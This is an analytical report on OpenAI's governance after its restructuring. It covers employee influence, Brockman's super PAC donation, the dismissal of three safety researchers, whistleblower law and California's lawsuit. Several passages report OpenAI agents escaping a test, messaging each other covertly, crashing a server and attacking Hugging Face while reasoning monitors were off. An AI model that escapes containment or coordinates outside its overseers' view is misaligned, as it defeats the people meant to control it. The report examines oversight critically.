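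The lawyers' claims that nonprofit control attracted talent and that OpenAI needed conventional equity to compete for it are in tension, but both can be true of different people. A safety researcher choosing an employer in 2020 may have cared most about who controlled it, while an engineer with an offer from Meta in 2025 may have cared about the shares. OpenAI did not publish a survey of its staff, so it had little basis for saying what employees as a whole wanted.

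### Does silence mean agreement?

Hundreds of people with OpenAI equity never publicly opposed the restructuring. Some surely approved of it, but it is very hard to estimate from their silence how many approved or at least did not mind.

Eighteen former employees signed at least one of the three public documents of 2024 and 2025. If half of the former employees who shared their concerns were willing to say so publicly, 36 people shared them. If only one in ten was willing, 180 did, more than a third of the 500 or so who may have signed exit agreements. Nobody knows what proportion was willing, but it was presumably low, because each signatory took on the risk alone while everyone who agreed with them shared any benefit.

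Several people who had signed the exit agreements turned out to object strongly, so their silence had not meant consent. Since mid-2024, former employees have had fewer reasons to fear for their equity, so their silence is now somewhat better evidence of agreement.

Decisions about selling shares are also hard to interpret. In October 2025, current and former employees sold only about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion of stock that OpenAI had approved for sale, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). OpenAI staff reportedly saw this as a "sign of employee confidence", in SiliconANGLE's words. But someone can expect a company's shares to rise and still dislike how it is run. The sale also came a few weeks before the recapitalization, so anyone who expected the end of the caps to raise the price had a good reason to wait.

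Recent hires now lose less money if they resign. OpenAI used to make new staff wait a year before any of their equity vested, and cut this to six months in April 2025. In December it ended the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. She presumably meant risks in their work, but the change also allows an employee who objects to the company's conduct to resign in her third month and keep the equity she has earned.

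## What influence do current employees have from inside?

OpenAI's employees have some influence over the company because they are expensive to lose and many could find work at Anthropic. This influence probably helped persuade Brockman in June 2026 not to give another $25 million to a political group that opposed stricter AI regulation. But employees have few formal powers, and little protection when the company turns against a handful of them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and it has never said publicly exactly what they did wrong.

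### Brockman's political donation

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. It formed in 2025 to help elect candidates friendly to the AI industry, and it campaigned against some candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI or a halt to building data centres. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the group said Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

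Brockman said he was giving the money in a personal capacity. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation. Both could be true, because the money was his own but he was also the company's president, and voters had little reason to separate his politics from OpenAI's.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages, reports that on 1 June 2026 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff an advance version of a blog post on the company's political position. In the published post, OpenAI wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and his wife had given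 $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

This was a limited concession. Brockman did not criticise the group's aims or ask for his money back, and by saying "at this time" he left himself free to give more later. He also didn't announce the decision, which became public only when The New York Times obtained the message at the end of September. Leading the Future could operate without more money from him, since it had received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

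Some employees were not satisfied. Stan reported that in July several pledged a total of over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That was less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had already given to the other side, so it mattered more as a public sign of disagreement than as campaign money. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI workers' political donations put them on the same side as their company's direct competitor.

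### Did the staff change his mind?

Lovely credited employees with forcing Brockman to back down. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, in its account of the leaked messages, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ* (2026), attributed his retreat to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic. The best evidence for the employees' influence is Brockman's own message, in which he said he regretted the effect on "people here". But he was writing to those people, so he had a reason to show that he had listened.

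Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, offered another explanation, putting more weight on public opinion, which had turned sharply against AI and data centres. Being linked to Leading the Future had become a liability for both candidates and AI companies. More than 100 Democratic campaign workers signed an open letter urging their party's leaders to refuse its money. The broader change in public opinion could have influenced Brockman's decision to stop, but the letter can't have, because it was written in September, three months after he told staff.

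The second payment was also late. Leading the Future told The New York Times in February that the payment would arrive by the end of March, but it had not arrived when Brockman wrote to staff in June. In a May interview, he had said that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He may already have been looking for a way out when staff pressed him.

The Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI caused the reversal. That seems about right, although the group had an obvious interest in saying so. The two kinds of pressure are hard to separate, because public anger about the donation gave employees more reason to be embarrassed by it.

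Giving in saved Brockman the $25 million he had been expected to donate to the super PAC. In 2023 Microsoft was prepared to spend an average of more than $30 million per person to hire OpenAI's staff. Losing even one or two valued researchers over this second donation could have cost OpenAI more than the donation itself.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment, had much less success. Korbak and Balesni studied chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can catch an AI model planning something harmful by reading its written reasoning. Wang helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which became the slogan of *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). In that statement, 1,171 employees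 of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI development.

The dismissals followed a serious security failure. In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

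OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers because an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company called this a breach of the trust it needs to do its work and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe what any of the three had done.

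Press reports later in October added some detail. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described a suspicion that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert.

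If that was the suspicion, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate. Model designs are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a competitor or a foreign government could benefit from a leak whatever the leaker's motives. Disappearing messages also remove the record that would show whether someone shared a secret. But they are a common privacy setting, and the missing record proves nothing either way.

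### The researchers' account

Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. On 8 October they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in which they gave a different explanation for each case.

Korbak had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied on X that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

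Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. By his account, board members and senior executives knew about this work, he checked with his managers throughout, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case was about her access to an executive's email inbox, which the executive had given her for recruiting. She had asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department had failed to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes, according to the letter.

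They also denied being the source for an article in The Information about new AI designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They wrote that they had no reason to leak the story because it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI and the researchers mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said they were. The researchers said the rules kept changing and that conduct had been normal a month earlier. Someone can break a confidentiality rule in good faith while doing safety work, so the researchers may have broken OpenAI's policies without having been warned. OpenAI gave the same reason for dismissing all three, but one may have had a weaker case than the others.

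Balesni went further than the letter, writing on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". There is little public evidence for this motive beyond the nature of their work.

It was at least the second such dispute that year. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". In both cases the company gave a reason unrelated to the employees' views on safety, and outsiders could not check it.

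### What they asked for

Korbak and colleagues did not ask for their jobs back. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company. Altman had committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and the three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict METR.
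- OpenAI should preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and neither it nor its competitors should go ahead with changes that would weaken monitoring further while they still rely on it for safety.
- OpenAI should publicly support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, and set out clear rules for how employees may work with them.

The last request would help OpenAI as well as its critics. If the company published the rules, an employee would know before sending a message whether it could get her fired, and OpenAI could more easily defend a dismissal.

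The researchers also wrote that how OpenAI had handled and discussed their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is plausible, particularly if staff believed that the company might examine their personal phones, but it is hard to verify. The letter names nobody who is afraid, as would be expected whether the claim was true or exaggerated. The three had also just lost their jobs and were hearing from people sympathetic enough to contact them.

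They ended by writing that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the phrase employees had posted in 2023 to get Altman back.

### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups. They gave Altman until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

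Representative Casar had been pressing OpenAI since before the dismissals. On 10 August he led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security failures. Both companies replied, but he complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been open enough.

The October letter also asked OpenAI to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. That request may have come too late, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

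The lawmakers belonged to the minority party and could not force Altman to reply, but their letter made it harder for OpenAI to treat the dismissals as a private personnel matter. Calling the dismissed employees "whistleblowers" assumes that they exposed wrongdoing, which the three denied. They said they had been doing their jobs and had not passed on any confidential information.

### Where employees can take a concern

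The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Only the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, has a clear power to overrule management.

| Channel | What it can decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | Whether the business must reduce a risk or halt a release | Its published powers concern AI systems, not the dismissal of staff |
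| Safety Advisory Group | Which safeguards to recommend for a model | Under the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI published in 2025, management makes the decision |
| Mission Advisory Council | Probably only what advice to give, judging by its name | Management could ignore the advice |
| Managers and the anonymous hotline | How to respond to a complaint | The people responding work for the company |
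| State and federal authorities | Whether to investigate or sue | They depend on someone telling them what is wrong |

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous should therefore try to reach the committee, but she has no comparable body inside OpenAI to turn to if she thinks she is about to lose her job for saying so.

Executives may not act on the concerns that employees report. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The employees had raised their concern through the proper channel, and they were apparently right about the risk.

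OpenAI also used to have more specialist teams through which employees could raise such concerns. The Next Web lists Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which OpenAI dissolved in 2024, and Mission Alignment, which it disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had also broken up the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said it had changed only one leader, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. A team leader who reports to senior executives can pass on a junior researcher's worry without naming her, which is harder when researchers are scattered among product teams.

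### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars the largest AI developers from punishing some employees who report certain dangers. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes most of OpenAI's safety researchers but not, say, its sales staff. The law also requires those developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state (Fortune, 2025).

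The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. She can report her concern to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, her managers or a colleague with authority to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

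A nonprofit such as METR or Redwood Research is not on that list. The law protects an employee who tells her manager that a model could help cause a disaster, but it generally does not protect her if she tells an outside researcher, even if the researcher understands the danger much better than the manager.

This would matter if any of the three sued under SB 53. Korbak's conversations with METR would not count as protected reports, but anything he or Balesni had told managers about catastrophic dangers might. Whoever sued would have to show that such a report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. It has not publicly explained which policies they had broken, but it would have to do so in court.

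### When pressure from inside works

Large numbers help, but they are not enough. In November 2023 almost the whole staff signed one letter and forced out the board. By 2026 OpenAI had thousands of employees, so near-unanimity would be much harder to organise. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Their support for Wang's idea did not protect her, because none of them had promised to act if she lost her job.

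Senior support didn't protect Balesni either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called monitorability "fragile" and said he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody could monitor. The researchers quoted him in support of their recommendations. An executive who shares an employee's goal may still approve the employee's dismissal, or have no say in it.

Brockman's donation was already embarrassing OpenAI when employees objected to it, and he could reduce the embarrassment by giving no more. Publicity about the dismissals instead gave the company a reason to defend itself. It had accused the researchers of a breach of trust before the dismissals became public, and reversing the decision would have meant admitting that the accusation was wrong.

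The most important factor was probably how much OpenAI would have to give up to meet each demand. Leading the Future could lose Brockman's second donation without any effect on OpenAI's products or fundraising. Following the researchers' recommendations on monitoring could require OpenAI to give up a design that made models more capable but their reasoning harder to read, perhaps while a competitor used it. The former employees had a similar experience in 2025, when OpenAI agreed to keep nonprofit control but not the profit caps, which mattered more to investors.

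Current employees can still threaten to stop working, which former employees can't. This threat is most effective while OpenAI can't easily replace them, which may not last. *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and resignations would do less harm to a company that needs fewer researchers.

Former employees have more freedom to speak, and in 2025 they could appeal to attorneys general with the power to block the restructuring. But their knowledge of the company goes out of date after they leave. To judge whether a new model is safe, outsiders need current staff to talk to them, as Korbak did with METR. If the dismissals have made employees afraid to have those conversations, OpenAI's outside critics have lost influence too.

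## Are the 2025 conditions being kept, and who checks?

OpenAI seems to have kept most of the October 2025 conditions that outsiders can check, including the one on separating its two boards. They cannot check the most important condition, which is that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are responsible for enforcing the conditions, and neither appears to have publicly accused OpenAI of breaking one. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, but it sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

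### What the states can do about a breach

The memorandum, as published by the California Attorney General, sets no penalties. If OpenAI broke a condition, Bonta's office could go to court, probably to seek an order to comply. It could also use its ordinary powers over charities, because it "expressly reserves all rights". Its promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, so a serious omission in 2025 could in theory reopen the whole deal. A judge would probably be reluctant to reopen it after investors had put in so much more money.

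Only the nonprofit signed the memorandum for OpenAI, although many of the promises are about what the PBC will do. If the PBC failed to publish its annual report, for instance, the state would presumably have to make the nonprofit use its control over the PBC to get the report published. Former employees are not parties to the memorandum and probably have no right to enforce it.

OpenAI must give California the contract that sets out the safety committee's right to approve the PBC's actions, and must give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The 21-day notice period for a change of control starts only once the state has all the material facts. Notice does not give Bonta a veto, so he would have to go to court to stop a proposal he disliked. The nonprofit pays for the state's experts only when they review one of these proposals, not when they investigate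 a security failure.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own published safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and Bonta's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

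In May OpenAI published a new framework to comply with SB 53. Not for Private Gain found it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework, which also covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The new framework mostly covers models deployed outside the company, so the law's fines may not apply to a failure during an internal test.

### Twenty conditions, one at a time

In September 2026, Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. A rating of "presumed kept" means little more than that nobody outside the company has seen a breach.

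| Condition | Rating | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters stay in California | Kept | OpenAI is still in San Francisco |
| The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | Kept | It still holds the Class N shares |
| Both organisations keep the same mission | Kept | OpenAI has announced no change since the restructuring |
| The PBC publishes the Charter | Kept | The Charter is online, with the promise to assist a rival |
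| The nonprofit's directors owe their duty to the mission | Presumed kept | OpenAI has announced no change |
| The nonprofit holds its charitable assets in California | Presumed kept | There is no sign of a transfer |
| The nonprofit approves major changes to the PBC | Presumed kept | There is no sign of an unapproved change |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Possibly broken | The rule exists, but the July attack raised doubts about practice |
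| The safety committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed kept | The contract is secret |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board | Presumed kept | Kolter is still the chair |
| The committee can halt releases | Kept | Kolter testified that it had requested delays |
| OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers | Partly kept | It has added protections, but Florida has sued it |
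| The PBC supplies the nonprofit with staff and resources | Possibly broken | No oversight staff are visible |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Too early to say | Christiano joined on 9 September |
| Most of the PBC's directors are independent | Possibly broken | Six of nine have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| The PBC has conflict policies and independent committees | Uncertain | OpenAI has not disclosed the details |
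| The PBC reports publicly on its mission every year | Too early to say | It had published no report by early September |
| Leaders meet the attorneys general | Presumed kept | The meetings are private |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of major changes | Presumed kept | No known event has required notice |
| Directors on both boards get annual training | Presumed kept | Nobody has confirmed it publicly |

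Campaigners who opposed the restructuring, and so had no reason to be generous, rated five conditions as kept, eight as presumed kept and only three as possibly broken.

OpenAI does not seem to have published its own account of how it is meeting each condition. The annual report would be the obvious place for one, but the memorandum does not set a date for the report or specify what evidence it must contain.

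### Paul Christiano's appointment

Board separation is the easiest condition to test, because anyone can compare the two boards' member lists. In July 2026 OpenAI added the same two directors to both boards, which left Kolter as the only director who sits on just one.

Paul Christiano became the second on 9 September, ahead of the late-October deadline. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, which Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI employee, now runs. Christiano has said he owns no OpenAI equity.

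He has one of 11 votes on the nonprofit's board and a seat on the Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a "non-voting observer" at the PBC. If he had a vote on the PBC's board, he would not satisfy the condition.

The memorandum guarantees observation rights only to the committee's chair, so OpenAI could probably withdraw Christiano's rights. If the committee's other members have not changed since November 2025, three of its five members still sit on the PBC's board.

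The memorandum says that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this could require someone who was already a director in October 2025 to leave the PBC's board. OpenAI appointed a newcomer instead. Its critics do not seem to have objected to this, and the OpenAI Report Card accepted that the appointment met the requirement.

The Report Card still called Christiano's appointment "the bare minimum" and said it looked like public relations after the July attack. The criticism is fair about the overlap between the boards, since nine of the 11 directors still sit on both, but less fair about Christiano himself. A company looking only for good publicity could have chosen someone less pessimistic, since he has said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptable.

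The OpenAI Foundation argued that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Some people in AI safety worried that Christiano would be less free to criticise OpenAI as a director. Both effects are likely, because he can now ask questions that no outside critic can but will often have to keep the answers confidential.

### Did OpenAI put the mission first?

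The attack on Hugging Face in July was the first big test of the rule on safety decisions. According to Not for Private Gain, agents OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The monitors that read models' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

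This was poor safety work, but it does not prove a breach. The rule limits what the PBC's directors may consider, so the state would need evidence, such as minutes or emails, that they had weighed investors' interests. The executives reportedly told worried employees that tests had to move quickly. That reply is closer to such evidence, but nobody has shown that the board took part in the decision.

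The safety committee seems to work when OpenAI is about to release a model. Kolter testified in May 2026 that its requests for more information had caused delays beyond the two it formally asked for, and that nobody had pushed back. But the July attack happened during testing. The committee also oversees model development, yet there is no public evidence that anyone told it about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

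It may also lack the staff to find such problems itself. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they work on grants and general operations. At Musk's trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the nonprofit's directors have not asked for oversight staff, they are mostly responsible for the failure, and the PBC may not be in breach.

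OpenAI probably complies formally with the condition on director independence, because the PBC's own board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only manager among its nine directors, so the other eight are independent under a narrow definition. In practice, however, the board has become less independent. Not for Private Gain counted six directors with business ties, including the two who joined in July, whose companies are OpenAI customers. That leaves three without such ties, down from four of eight in October 2025.

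### The OpenAI Report Card

The OpenAI Report Card, published online in October 2026, is probably by EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of Californian nonprofits. The report card refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and the Economic Security Project announced a letter from the coalition asking him to review OpenAI's compliance and have the nonprofit's assets independently valued.

The Report Card judges OpenAI by its duties under both the memorandum and the law. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control and board governance "but not the intent". On AI safety, it says the company removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams.

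Its best evidence concerns conflicts of interest. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. D'Angelo also sat on the safety committee. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI had already asked Bonta to investigate the contract. Such a contract can be lawful if the directors with a stake disclose it and leave the decision to others, but it is hard to tell whether they followed OpenAI's conflict policy without seeing the policy.

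The section on safety is a weaker test of compliance, because no condition forbids OpenAI from reorganising its safety teams, and the company denies disbanding one of the four that the Report Card counts as dissolved. According to the Report Card, the mission's wording changed at the time of the restructuring, while Not for Private Gain found no change afterwards. Both can be right, in which case OpenAI weakened the wording without breaking the condition.

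EyesOnOpenAI never wanted the current structure. The Report Card says it was "never realistic" to expect that structure to put the mission first, so better compliance would probably not have changed its overall conclusion.

Members of the coalition have also sought help outside California. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) called on the SEC to intervene before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The memorandum protects nonprofit control only "so long as" the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, and the nonprofit's board can give them up. Not for Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive a stock-market listing.

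### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, accusing them of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about how carefully they tested the models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

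The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by the community. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations.

He also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, but the orders to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties. Any penalty the nonprofit paid would also come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

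The lawsuit does not try to enforce the 2025 conditions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the competition and nuisance statutes in its caption, and its introduction mentions neither the memorandum nor charity law. The competition and nuisance claims are probably easier to prove, because the state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did, without having to show what its directors were thinking. The memorandum does not prevent the lawsuit, because it preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

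The complaint says that OpenAI "continues to stonewall" the investigation and answered subpoenas mostly with public material. This accusation does bear on the conditions, because OpenAI agreed in the memorandum to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" in connection with their regular meetings. If the accusation is true, the rating of "presumed kept" for those meetings looks generous.

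Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quoted OpenAI's reply that it had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems, but Not for Private Gain considered OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because so many agents had worked together.

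### What former employees can do now

Few of the former employees who fought the restructuring seem to be monitoring it in public, and none of them signed Not for Private Gain's September 2026 assessment.

Former employees could be useful witnesses in California's case. The complaint blames the July attack on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. People who worked at OpenAI in 2026 could help prove or disprove this, but those who left in 2024 know much less about it. The three dismissed safety researchers would be obvious people to ask, and a confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse them from answering a subpoena.

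The California Attorney General quotes "current and former employees" as warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The words match Christiano's statement on joining the nonprofit's board. He may not have meant to contribute, but the state is using his warning against the charity he helps to run.

The others cannot judge compliance because they lack the safety committee's contract and documents showing what staff and money the PBC has offered the nonprofit, how the board decides which directors are independent, and what anyone told the committee before the July attack. Bonta's office has had trouble getting information even with subpoenas. By its account, the internal material OpenAI handed over included only redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.
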